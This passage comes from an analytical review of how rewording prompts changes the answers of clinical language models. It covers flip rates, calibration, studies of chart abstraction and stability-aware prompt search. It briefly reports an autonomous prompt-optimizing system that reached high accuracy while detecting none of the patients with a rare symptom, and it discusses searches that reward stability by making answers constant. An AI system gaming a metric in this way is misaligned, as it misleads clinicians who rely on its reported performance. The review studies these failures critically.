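|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 35% and 35% | 36% | 40% |
| Diabetica-7B | 30% and 32% | 30% | 25% |
| Diabetica-o1 | 33% and 34% | 48% | 37% |

Running the same prompts on another computer changed about as many answers as rewording them did. These models were also only moderately more accurate than guessing among five options, which would be right 20% of the time. Most likely, many answers were nearly tied, so any small change could switch which one the model chose. Rewriting the prompt more carefully would do little to help such a model.

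D'Amario and colleagues also ran identical prompts ten times with sampling. At a temperature of 0.3, Diabetica-7B gave the same answer in all ten runs on 29 questions, and was wrong on 16 of them. At a temperature of 1, it did so on only ten questions, and was wrong on seven.

### How many notes and paraphrases

Adding notes usually improves the estimate of the flip rate more than adding paraphrases does. The 95% confidence interval around the hospital's mean flip rate is about ±3.4 percentage points. Treating the 600 answers as independent would give ±2.6 points, which is too narrow because answers about the same note tend to flip together. Doubling the notes to 400 would narrow the interval from ±3.4 to about ±2.4 points, while doubling the paraphrases to six would narrow it only to about ±3.0.

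Testing more paraphrases helps find a rare wording that causes many errors. If one in ten plausible rewordings is that bad, a test with three paraphrases has a 73% chance of missing all of them. With ten paraphrases the chance is 35%, and getting it below 5% takes 29. A hospital could run a few paraphrases on all its notes to measure the flip rate, then try many more on a smaller set to look for bad wordings.

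### Evidence from small open models

Alkaeed and colleagues' test is the most careful one on small models because they checked the paraphrases so thoroughly. They tested 16 open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Half of the 200 questions came from MedQA, a collection of US-style licensing questions, and half from DiagnosisQA.

Mean flip rates ranged from 7% to 17%. Worst-case instability was much higher, at 18% to 34% on DiagnosisQA and 15% to 37% on MedQA. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes. Abbreviations and passive sentences generally mattered less. Medical training made no consistent difference when Alkaeed and colleagues compared medical models with general ones of the same family and size.

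Worst-case instability needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that gets few questions right has few correct answers that rewording could turn wrong. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest instability, at 15%, but answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the highest instability, at 37%, and was also the most accurate model, at 72%.

Confidence scores were of little use in predicting whether rewording would change an answer. They shifted by only 0.04 to 0.09 on average when the wording changed, and models with larger shifts did not reliably change more answers.

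Compression may account for part of the instability. Alkaeed and colleagues stored the models' parameters in 4 bits each to save memory, then reran eight of the models at 16 bits. They describe the effect on stability as small, but for LLaMA 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, compression raised the mean flip rate from 3% to 7% and worst-case instability from 12% to 20%. A hospital that runs a compressed model on its own computers should test the compressed version.

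*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, by the same lead researcher, offers much weaker evidence. It tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 exam questions in each of three conditions: unchanged, with medical terms replaced, and with sentences restructured. The models' "response rate", the share of valid responses, fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentences were restructured.

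The paper's conclusion calls these figures accuracy, but a valid answer can still be wrong. If GPT-3.5's 99% were accuracy, it would be far above the 86% that the newer GPT-4o scored on questions from the same collection in the calibration study by Boie and colleagues. The paper reports no flip rate, so its results don't show how many individual answers changed. The results are evidence of a small loss of usable responses, but they don't justify the paper's broad warning that minor changes in phrasing can produce harmful advice.

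*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested five models with five prompt styles on three sets of clinical questions. Prompts that told the model to play a role reduced accuracy throughout. Assigning a role adds to the instruction rather than only rewording it, but it is a common edit, and a hospital should include it in its tests if staff are likely to make it.

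Rewording also changes the answers of models that read images. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

### When the patient's story changes

Rewording a patient's story is riskier for the tester than rewording an instruction, because a small change of tone may carry medical information. A patient who sounds unsure about a symptom may be less likely to have it. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested physicians as well as models. The researchers changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more colourful or more uncertain. Physicians and five models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician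 saw two versions of the same case.

GPT-4o was initially slightly more accurate than the physicians, at 91.7% against 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the language became more colourful. To rule out real changes of meaning, Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. On those cases, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. It fell by only 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, which was the least accurate model to begin with.

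The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases. It stayed steady partly because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians' majority view didn't change. The models' drops in accuracy are still informative, but they understate how many answers changed, because a change from wrong to right cancels out a change from right to wrong.

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested newer models with AI-MASLD, a set of stress tests. In one test, the models had to identify the patient's most urgent problem in 40 cases, each worded first in medical terms and then in a patient's own words. The flip rate here is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the rewording.

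| Model | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 2 of 39 each (5%) |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed to 4 bits | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Qwen3-8B with extra medical training | 10 of 34 (29%) |

With 39 cases, an observed rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. The gap between the large models and the two small ones is probably real, but the gap between the two small ones could easily be due to chance.

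The published example also changes more than the wording. The medical version lists sudden chest pain, a scraped knee and hair loss. In the patient's version, the chest pain comes last, and the patient asks for hair treatment first. A model that put hair loss first would make a dangerous mistake, but the patient's request could have caused it.

GPT-5 did worse on another AI-MASLD test, losing 9 of 33 right answers (27%). According to the paper's methods, that test introduces a contradiction between the patient's account and the medical findings, such as a patient with signs of alcohol-related liver disease who denies drinking. This changes the facts of the case, so the 27% does not measure prompt stability, though it may still matter to a hospital whose patients talk to the model directly.

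### Whether the strongest models are stable

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of strong and weak models under reworded instructions. Models judged whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal, using four equivalent prompts written in different clinical styles. The study measured agreement between the prompts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The hospital's four wordings would score about 0.74 if each gave "yes" equally often.

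| Model | Kappa, with images and text swapped or removed | Kappa, with irrelevant past reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MedGemma | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

If a model calls half the X-rays abnormal, a kappa of 0.75 means that rewording the prompt changes its answer on about 12% of them, and a kappa of 0.95 means about 2.5%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were therefore very stable in one experiment and about as unstable as the hospital's invented model in the other. The lower scores may reflect harder inputs, because that experiment deliberately included some images that conflicted with their reports. Some of the changes in GPT-5's answers may also be sampling noise. Restrepo and colleagues describe their decoding as deterministic, but OpenAI's interface has rejected low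 temperature settings for at least some GPT-5 models.

For models released in 2026, there is evidence on reordering prompts but little on rewording them. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and four open models on conversations between emergency nurses and patients. The models rated urgency from 1 to 5 at several points in each conversation. Shuffling the exchanges changed every model's agreement with the correct ratings at every point.

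Partway through, a shuffled conversation has presented different facts from the original, so only the final ratings compare the same content. Shuffling may have affected even those by disturbing the sequence of events. Srirag and colleagues also tried moving only the opening exchanges, which contain the patient's main complaint, to the end. Every model's final agreement with the correct ratings then returned to its usual level. This does not fit well with their claim that whatever comes first determines the model's decision. It suggests that the models needed the complaint but could use it wherever it appeared. The study also reports overall agreement, which can stay the same while individual ratings change.

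*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) tested models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on scoring the risk that a patient will need hospital care. Framing the task as logical reasoning changed how irrelevant details about the patient affected Claude's scores. That framing may call for a different way of working, so it is closer to a new instruction than a paraphrase.

Rewording therefore still changed answers in the strongest models of late 2025, though less often than in most small ones. None of these studies measured how often rewording a prompt without changing its meaning alters the clinical answers of a leading model released in 2026. The trend is encouraging, but *Hallucination-R1* found that on general-knowledge questions, stronger models made fewer errors per paraphrase and still failed in the worst case. Even a low rate can matter at scale. If a new prompt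 changed 2% of answers, 60 entries would change in a register built from 3,000 notes.

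## The Century Health experiments on chart abstraction

Kolbeinsson and colleagues at Century Health ran three experiments to examine whether a hospital could detect an unstable prompt from the accuracy and confidence it already measures. They asked whether a model's confidence predicts which answers flip, whether more accurate prompts are also more stable, and whether an automatic search can find prompts that are both accurate and stable.

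### The tasks and the product behind them

Two of the study's three tasks come from MedAlign, a dataset of patient records and instructions about them. For *MEDALIGN*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) asked 15 clinicians to write instructions for an imagined AI assistant, such as a request to summarise a patient's asthma care plan. The clinicians wrote without seeing a patient's record, so software then searched for records that fitted and found a relevant one for 303 instructions. Clinicians noted whether each instruction could apply to that patient (a question about smoking history would not suit an infant) and wrote a reference answer. Nine clinicians also marked the answers of six models, including GPT-4, as correct or incorrect.

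The Century Health team had newer models predict these judgements. In the applicability task, a model decides whether an instruction suits a patient, and in the correctness task, whether an answer is right. In the third task, a model reads a clinic note and assigns one of six labels for the subtype of multiple sclerosis, much as in the hospital's register. Only this third task is chart abstraction in the strict sense, because the two MedAlign tasks call for a judgement that the record doesn't state.

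For each prompt, a language model wrote three paraphrases. The flip rates below are mean flip rates.

Century Health has a commercial interest in the subject. A group of neurology practices has used the company's extraction product, CHARM, to build a multiple sclerosis registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Using AI to Power a Real-World MS Disease Registry* (2025). HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the company raised $5 million in seed funding, has several of the largest drug companies as customers and puts CHARM's accuracy at 97%. Kolbeinsson and colleagues write that the company now measures flip rates before it releases a new prompt or model, so it would benefit if customers came to expect such tests. But the experiments tested other companies' models, not CHARM. The 97% figure can't be compared with the study's results, and it doesn't measure how often rewording changes CHARM's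 answers.

### Confidence and flips

The first experiment used MedGemma 4B, a small open medical model, on the applicability task. For each case, the researchers compared the flip rate with the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely labels. For a yes-or-no answer, the confidence score determines the margin. The hospital's high band, with a confidence of 0.95, has a margin of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and its low band has a margin of 0.20.

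Cases that never flipped had margins close to 1, and the typical margin fell as the flip rate rose. But the relationship was weak. Spearman's correlation, which compares how two measures rank the cases and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.204 between margin and stability (p = 0.056). These values imply a sample of about 88 cases and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.40. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call the result borderline and conclude that certainty is not a reliable proxy for stability. But a sample this small can't rule out that certainty is a moderately useful proxy.

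A larger test of a related model found a stronger link between uncertainty and flipped answers. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma 4B and gave it 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with about five paraphrases each. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which ranks yes-or-no answers in the same order as the margin does. Rewording flips an answer most easily when yes and no are nearly tied, and entropy separated the questions whose answers flipped from those whose answers didn't with an AUROC of 0.82. At the study's flip rate, that AUROC is equivalent to a Spearman correlation of about 0.38, nearly twice the Century Health figure.

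Alkaeed and colleagues found a weak association between confidence and flips, but this doesn't contradict the finding here because they measured how much confidence changed when the wording changed, not how high it was to begin with.

### The claim about calibration

According to the study's abstract, models "can appear well-calibrated yet remain fragile to paraphrases". The results don't test this claim directly. The methods section lists expected calibration error and curves of accuracy against coverage, but the results include only margins, flip rates and conformal prediction sets.

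Margin measures a model's confidence, which can be high whether or not its answers are right. In the tests by Alkaeed and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B was very poorly calibrated on the MedQA questions. Its margins were mostly large and its confidence averaged 0.90, but it got 40% of the questions right.

The conformal results are weak evidence of how well the models were calibrated. The open models' prediction sets contained the correct label about 90% to 97% of the time, and some models needed much larger sets than others to achieve this. Conformal coverage can reach its target even when a model is badly calibrated, and larger sets indicate poor discrimination more than poor calibration. None of the study's figures compares a model's calibration error with its flip rate. The researchers had no output probabilities for the commercially hosted models, so they could measure only flips.

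The claim is probably still true, and Sadanandan and Behzadan provide direct evidence for it. After temperature scaling, their X-ray model had an ECE of 0.036 and an accuracy of 91%, but at least one paraphrase still changed its answer on 13% of the questions. Temperature scaling can't remove these flips because it never changes which of two answers is more likely, and even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.55 means the two answers are almost equally likely.

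Their results also show that a good confidence score can identify many of the flips. When the model abstained on the least certain 20% of questions, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and its flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. A hospital using such a threshold would therefore have fewer unstable answers, but still some. It is unclear whether the same would hold for clinic notes, because the study used X-rays and the researchers had trained the model to answer consistently.

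### Prompts with similar accuracy

In the second experiment, the Century Health team wrote several equivalent prompts for the applicability task, ran them on Llama 3 70B, and plotted each prompt's accuracy against its flip rate. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, and some accurate prompts were unstable.

Chance accounts for some of that spread. The study's test sets had 50 to 200 cases. With 50 notes instead of 200, the confidence interval around the hospital's mean flip rate would widen from ±3.4 to about ±6.8 percentage points. Two equally stable prompts could then easily differ by several points. The results include no baseline from rerunning identical prompts, so it is unclear how many flips the new wording caused.

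The third experiment supports the same conclusion more strongly. When the researchers searched for accurate prompts for the multiple sclerosis task, GPT-OSS-20B ended with an accuracy of 87.3% and a flip rate of 17.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 83.3% and 7.3%. The accuracy gap is two notes out of 50, so the models were about equally accurate, but GPT-OSS-20B changed its answers more than twice as often. Someone choosing between them on accuracy alone would have missed this difference. And since GPT-OSS-20B got only 12.7% of the notes wrong with its original prompt, at least a quarter of its flips must have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

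When Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared models with one another, the larger ones tended to be both more accurate and more stable. Accuracy and stability may not be linked in this way among small models. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* found that accuracy and consistency were independent, and warned that clinicians may come to trust a model that is consistently wrong.

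### Searching for a stable prompt

The third experiment tested whether software can find prompts that are accurate and stable. It gives each candidate prompt *P* the score

J(*P*) = λ_perf · F(*P*) + λ_stab · S(*P*)

where F is the prompt's performance on the task, S is its stability, and the two λ values set how much each one counts. With λ_perf = 1 and λ_stab = 0, the search considers accuracy alone. The joint search used 0.5 for both.

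In each round of the search, a language model proposes new versions of the current prompt. The software runs each version and its three paraphrases on the test cases, calculates the score, and uses it to choose the starting point for the next round. With 50 cases, scoring one version takes 200 runs.

Suppose F is accuracy and S is 1 minus the mean flip rate. The hospital's prompt, with 76% accuracy and a 12% flip rate, would score 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.82. A new prompt with 74% accuracy and a 4% flip rate would score 0.85. The joint search would therefore select the new prompt, while the accuracy-only search would keep the old one.

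The researchers ran both searches for three models on all three tasks. They used a fixed set of 50 cases for each task and repeated every search with three random seeds. The table gives the average results at the end of the searches.

| Task | Model | Accuracy: accuracy-only → joint | Flip rate: accuracy-only → joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% → 78.7% | 7.8% → 4.7% |
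| Applicability | Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3% → 52.7% | 30.9% → 3.6% |
| Applicability | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% → 64.7% | 24.9% → 24.2% |
| Correctness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% → 65.3% | 8.9% → 1.8% |
| Correctness | Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7% → 57.3% | 22.9% → 16.9% |
| Correctness | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% → 53.3% | 45.3% → 26.2% |
| MS subtype | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% → 84.0% | 7.3% → 8.2% |
| MS subtype | Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7% → 68.0% | 22.0% → 19.6% |
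| MS subtype | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% → 88.0% | 17.1% → 15.6% |

The joint search ended with a lower flip rate in eight of the nine pairs and lower accuracy in seven. On average, the flip rate fell by 7.4 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. Two pairs, Llama-4 Maverick on applicability and GPT-OSS-20B on correctness, account for 70% of the total fall in flips. The median changes were a fall of 3.1 points in the flip rate and a fall of 3.4 in accuracy.

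Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as sometimes modest, which is true of several pairs, but Llama-4 Maverick lost 10.6 points on applicability and 8.7 on multiple sclerosis. On the hospital's 200 notes, losses of that size would mean 21 and 17 extra errors.

The joint search helped least on chart abstraction. On the multiple sclerosis task, the flip rate rose slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by about 2 points for the other two models, changes no larger than the variation between seeds. The researchers attribute the rise to Claude Haiku 4.5 already being stable. But its flip rate after the accuracy-only search was almost the same on the other two tasks, where the joint search did lower it.

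The joint search also seems to have missed better prompts. If J is calculated from the averages in the table, as for the hospital's prompt, the accuracy-only search ended with the higher joint score in three pairs. Two of those differences are tiny, but for Llama-4 Maverick on multiple sclerosis the accuracy-only search scored 0.77 and the joint search 0.74, even though only the joint search was designed to raise J. A longer or better search might therefore achieve the same stability with a smaller loss of accuracy.

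The results section has no mention of separate test cases. If the software chose prompts by their scores on the same 50 cases that produced the table, the final figures are probably too favourable. Miao and colleagues ask authors to tune prompts on separate cases for this reason. Running the search with three seeds doesn't solve the problem, because each run uses the same cases.

The flip rate might also fall because the paraphrases became milder. A language model writes three paraphrases for each new prompt. If the search arrives at a prompt with rigid wording, the model may change less of it, and the flip rate would fall even though a colleague's freer rewording would cause as many flips as before. The researchers acknowledge that their paraphrases may not resemble vendor templates, local formatting or the phrasing of non-native speakers. Running every final prompt against a fixed list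 of rewordings by hospital staff would be a fairer test.

### Stable answers and constant answers

A search that rewards stability can favor a prompt that makes the model ignore the case. A prompt that made the hospital's model answer "yes" to every note, with 60% accuracy and no flips, would have a joint score of 0.80, just below the real prompt's 0.82. If stability counted for 60% of the score instead of half, the always-"yes" prompt would score higher than the real one.

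Llama-4 Maverick's result on applicability, the most dramatic in the table, looks like this. Its flip rate fell to 3.6% while its accuracy fell to 52.7%. The reported average and spread imply that the three searches ended with 26, 26 and 27 right answers out of 50. A model that gave nearly every case the same answer would produce such figures if that answer was right for about half of the cases. So would a model that gave different answers to different cases, rarely changed them, and was wrong about half the time. A count of how often the model gave each answer would show which happened, but the paper doesn't report one.

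The correctness task has a similar problem. Clinicians judged 46% of answers correct, averaged over the six models that Fleming and colleagues tested. If the 50 cases had the same mix, a program that always answered "incorrect" would be right about 54% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B scored 58.0% after the accuracy-only search and 53.3% after the joint one, so it may have learned almost nothing about the task. Its flip rate of 45.3% is close to the 50% that coin tosses would give. A hospital would reject this model for its low accuracy before testing its stability.

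Other researchers have run the missing check. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, after retraining on X-ray questions, a model changed its answer when the question was reworded for 7 of 158 questions, down from 23. Accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.3%. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions, and the retrained model answered "yes" 76 times and "no" 82 times, so it had not become more consistent by giving every question the same answer.

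Counting answers can miss a model that varies its answers with the question but ignores the patient. *PSF-Med* tested for this by replacing X-rays with blank images. MedGemma 27B flipped on 9.4% of questions, about half as many as MedGemma 4B, but it gave the same answer to 85% of questions when the image was blank, compared with 66% for the smaller model. The hospital could run a similar test by swapping each note for another patient's and checking that the answers change when they should.

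Automatic searches can fail in this way even when they optimize only for accuracy. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrote its own prompts to detect symptoms in clinical notes. For a symptom present in 3% of cases, the system reached 95% accuracy but detected none of the patients who had it. A reward for stability would raise such a prompt's score further.

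One remedy is to reward answers for being correct under every wording, rather than merely for staying the same. *Beyond Magic Words* (Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search designed to preserve accuracy under paraphrasing and reports better results than searching for accuracy alone, though not specifically on clinical tasks. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested only their own method and do not claim it is the best.

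### Later tests on patient records

No one appears to have repeated the Century Health experiments. Outsiders could repeat only the MedAlign part, because the company's rules forbid sharing the multiple sclerosis notes. The version of the paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICLR has a lightly reworded abstract and makes the same claims.

The closest later study is *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026). It tested two models from March 2026, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, on hospital discharge summaries, both at a temperature of 0. Three prompts asked for the same information in different formats: continuous prose, a request to quote the evidence first, and a questionnaire. One item was the main reason for admission, which the models chose from 47 labels.

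Switching between prompts changed the main reason on about 12% of the summaries with GPT-5.4 and on 26% to 32% with GPT-5.4-nano. Switching between the two models while keeping the same prompt changed it on 46% to 48%. A hospital that tests every prompt edit but accepts new models untested would be guarding against the smaller risk. These prompts differ more than ordinary paraphrases do, so 12% is probably too high an estimate for simple rewording. Murin also had no reference standard, so the study can't show which answers were right.

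Each summary also had 17 items for the model to mark "yes", "no" or "not documented", such as whether the patient had cognitive impairment. Only 1.9% of the disagreements across prompts were between "yes" and "no". More than two-thirds were between "no" and "not documented", over whether the note rules something out or just doesn't mention it. After Murin merged those two labels, agreement between GPT-5.4's answers rose from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.91. The hospital's yes-or-no question already merges them under "no". If the hospital asked for the exact subtype instead, it should expect more flips, many of them on notes that don't state the subtype.

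Murin also used GPT-5.4 to rewrite the questionnaire prompt where its answers repeatedly differed from those of the other two prompts. After two rounds, the targeted disagreements had fallen from 547 to 75 on the 150 summaries used for the rewriting. Overall agreement between the three prompts then had a kappa of 0.70, both on those summaries and on 150 others not used for the rewriting. The Century Health results lack this kind of check on new cases.

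Neither study tracked patient outcomes. Kolbeinsson and colleagues list this among their limitations and call the link between prompt stability and patient safety indirect. For a research register, it would be more direct to test whether the flipped labels change the findings of studies that use the register, but neither team did.

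## Whether prompt stability belongs in clinical validation

Kolbeinsson and colleagues want validation to include a test of prompt stability. Their argument runs through several parts of their paper and rests on four premises:

1. Best practice for validating clinical language models now consists of accuracy, calibration and selective prediction.
2. People change prompts after validation.
3. A system can do well on all three measures while a reworded prompt changes many of its answers.
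4. A stability test detects this at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion follows if all four claims are true, but the evidence for them is uneven. The argument can hold without the claim about best practice.

### What best practice consists of

The paper cites only MedAlign, the source of two of its three tasks, for its claim about best practice. MedAlign is a dataset, not a guide to validation. Fleming and colleagues, who published it in March 2024, gave six models the same prompt template, had clinicians mark and rank the answers, and checked whether automatic scores could reproduce the rankings. Their study supports the claim that evaluators measure accuracy, but not that they measure calibration or selective prediction.

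The study came closest to selective prediction by accident, when Microsoft's content filter blocked at least one version of GPT-4 on 44 of the 303 instructions, probably because the records described parts of the body. Fleming and colleagues first counted blocked answers as wrong, which gave GPT-4 an accuracy of 60.1% when it could read up to 32,000 tokens of a record. Leaving out the 44 instructions raised this to 69.9%. How evaluators count missing answers matters, but this filter reacted to words in the record rather than to the model's confidence.

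Surveys of the field don't support the claim either. Alkaeed and colleagues report that only 1.2% of the 519 studies reviewed by Bedi and colleagues, or about six, measured calibration. Ferreira and Rosa also found that only a minority of studies reported it. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 196 studies that used real patient records. It counted 22 general metrics and another 35 from natural language processing, and found that studies with the same goal often used different ones.

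*Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025), which is written for hospitals, also differs from the supposed best practice. It proposes judging a model's responses by five criteria: accuracy, consistency, faithfulness to the patient's chart, traceable sources and ethics. It doesn't include calibration or abstention. Consistency here means that responses are reproducible and stable over time. If they aren't, the paper suggests adjusting the temperature or the prompt, and then trying another model. Each of these changes alters the system, so the hospital would have to measure its accuracy again.

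"Best practice" might instead mean what evaluators ought to do, whether or not many do it. By that definition, there are strong grounds for including calibration, but also for including prompt stability, since the scheme that Zhang and colleagues adopted from Bedi and colleagues already covers paraphrasing.

This does little to weaken the rest of the argument, since a hospital that measures only accuracy is even less likely to notice unstable answers than one that also measures calibration and selective prediction. But a hospital that already has labelled notes and confidence scores should check calibration before testing stability, because it can do so without running the model again.

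### How often people change prompts

Kolbeinsson and colleagues base this premise on their experience of running CHARM, and don't count how often vendors, hospitals or local teams edit prompts.

The best available count of prompt changes comes from outside medicine. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced prompts through the version histories of open-source software projects. They found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 projects and sorted the changes into 1,463 separate edits.

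| Kind of edit | Share of edits | Should the answers stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an instruction, example or other component | 30.1% | Not necessarily |
| Changing what a component means | 25.5% | Not necessarily |
| Removing a component | 8.8% | Not necessarily |
| Rephrasing without a change of meaning | 17.4% | Yes |
| Formatting, spelling and reordering | 14.8% | Yes |
| Other | 3.5% | Unclear |

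Only about a third of the edits in the study were of a kind that shouldn't change the answers. Testing with paraphrases can't predict the effects of the others. If a hospital adds "count a suspected diagnosis as no" to its prompt, some answers ought to change, and the hospital needs labelled notes to check whether the right ones did. Developers also tend to combine the two kinds of edit. The most common combination was a new instruction or constraint with some rephrasing.

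The percentages are approximate because it can be hard to tell a rephrasing from a change of meaning. When two researchers independently coded the same 65 changes, their labels overlapped by 65% on average.

It is also unclear how often prompts change. The researchers examined 1,568 active projects and found prompt changes in only 243, or 15%. The true share is probably higher, since their extraction tool often captured only fragments of prompts. But the study gives no rate per month or year, and a hospital with a formal approval process may edit its prompts less often than a software project.

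The study's findings on record-keeping are more worrying. Developers mentioned the prompt in only 204 of their 931 descriptions of these updates (21.9%), and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to run the old and new prompts from 101 projects that had documented their changes, but only seven had suitable test cases or example inputs. If clinical vendors work similarly, a hospital may not learn that a prompt has changed, and the vendor may not have checked what the change did.

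The premise is therefore true only in a form too weak to support the argument. People change prompts, often without testing the result, but most of the changes are not paraphrases. Vendors also retire old models, so a hospital that never changes its prompt will still eventually run a different system. In Murin's study of discharge summaries, changing the model altered far more answers than changing the prompt did.

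### Identical scores, different answers

Accuracy, calibration and selective prediction can all miss instability. Suppose the hospital tries a second prompt on its 200 notes, and every note keeps the same confidence score and each band has the same number of errors. Accuracy is then still 76%, the ECE is still 0.075, and the AUROC and the selective accuracy at each threshold are unchanged.

| Confidence band | Notes | Errors under each prompt | Fewest answers that can differ | Most answers that can differ |
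|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Middle | 60 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| Low | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 48 | 0 | 96 |

The two prompts can disagree on any even number of notes, from zero if both fail on the same 48 to 96 if they never fail on the same note. In the most extreme case, the second prompt reverses every answer in the low band and accuracy there remains 50%.

This shows that the three measures can miss instability, not that they usually do. Real models fall between the extremes. The Century Health experiments and the X-ray study by Sadanandan and Behzadan both found cases in which models scored well despite a substantial number of flips.

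### How accuracy limits disagreement

Accuracy does put a ceiling on instability. If each case has one correct label, two prompts that are both right must give the same answer. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so

share of answers that differ ≤ error rate of prompt A + error rate of prompt B

This holds for any number of labels. The ceiling falls quickly as accuracy rises.

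| Accuracy of both prompts | Most answers that can differ | On 200 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 48% | 96 |
| 90% | 20% | 40 |
| 95% | 10% | 20 |
| 99% | 2% | 4 |

Prompt stability therefore matters more for a mediocre system than for an excellent one. If every wording the hospital might use were 99% accurate on these notes, the system would automatically meet the hospital's pass mark of at most 4 changed answers.

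But the hospital usually knows the accuracy of only one wording, and 95% accuracy with one prompt does not guarantee any level of accuracy with an untested one. The ceiling also doesn't apply to summaries or advice, where two answers can differ and both be good.

There is a lower limit as well. If one prompt is right on a case and the other is wrong, their answers must differ, so

share of answers that differ ≥ the difference between the two error rates

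The hospital can use this without labels. If a new prompt changes 2% of the answers on a set of notes, its accuracy on those notes can differ from the old prompt's by at most 2 percentage points. If it changes 12%, accuracy could be up to 12 points higher or lower.

### Whether it matters which notes are wrong

Someone might fairly object that if two prompts are both 76% accurate, the hospital has no reason to care that they get different notes wrong, because the register contains 48 errors either way.

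This objection is largely right for a register that the hospital builds once with a single prompt. It is weaker when the hospital uses different prompts at different times. If the hospital labels last year's notes with one prompt and this year's with another, and rewording changes 12% of answers, about 12% of patients would appear to join or leave the relapsing-remitting group even if their notes recorded the same thing. A researcher studying the disease could mistake some of those changes for progression. The hospital can avoid this by running the new prompt on the old notes too, but only if someone tells it that the prompt has changed.

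Changing the prompt can also shift errors from one group of patients to another. If a new prompt corrects the model's errors on ten notes from younger patients but introduces errors on ten notes from patients over 65, overall accuracy stays the same while accuracy for the older patients falls. Reporting accuracy by group would reveal this, provided that someone recalculates it for the new prompt.

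Counting flips is useful even when the flips themselves do no harm, because each one reveals an error. Two different answers to the same yes-or-no question about a note can't both be right. If two prompts disagree on 12% of several thousand unlabelled notes, their error rates on those notes must add up to at least 12%. The hospital can't learn that from an accuracy figure based on 200 other notes.

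### What a stability test costs

Running three paraphrases of a prompt on 200 notes takes 600 extra runs. Repeating the original prompt and all three paraphrases once, to separate the effect of rewording from random variation, takes another 800. The test needs no reference standard. Labelling the 200 notes to create one would take two neurologists about 33 hours combined if each spent five minutes per note, plus a third neurologist's time to settle any disagreements.

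Someone still has to check that the paraphrases mean the same as the original, and how long this takes depends on what the hospital rewords. A reviewer can read three versions of an instruction in a few minutes, however many notes the hospital tests them on. Reworded notes take much longer to check, because every note needs its own set of paraphrases. Alkaeed and colleagues allowed their clinician three weeks to review the 1,776 rewrites that had passed an automatic check. A hospital could test reworded instructions before each release, but probably not reworded notes.

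Stability alone doesn't show that a system works, because a system that gives every case the same answer has a flip rate of zero. Any report of a flip rate should therefore include accuracy on the same notes.

### Using instability as a reason to abstain

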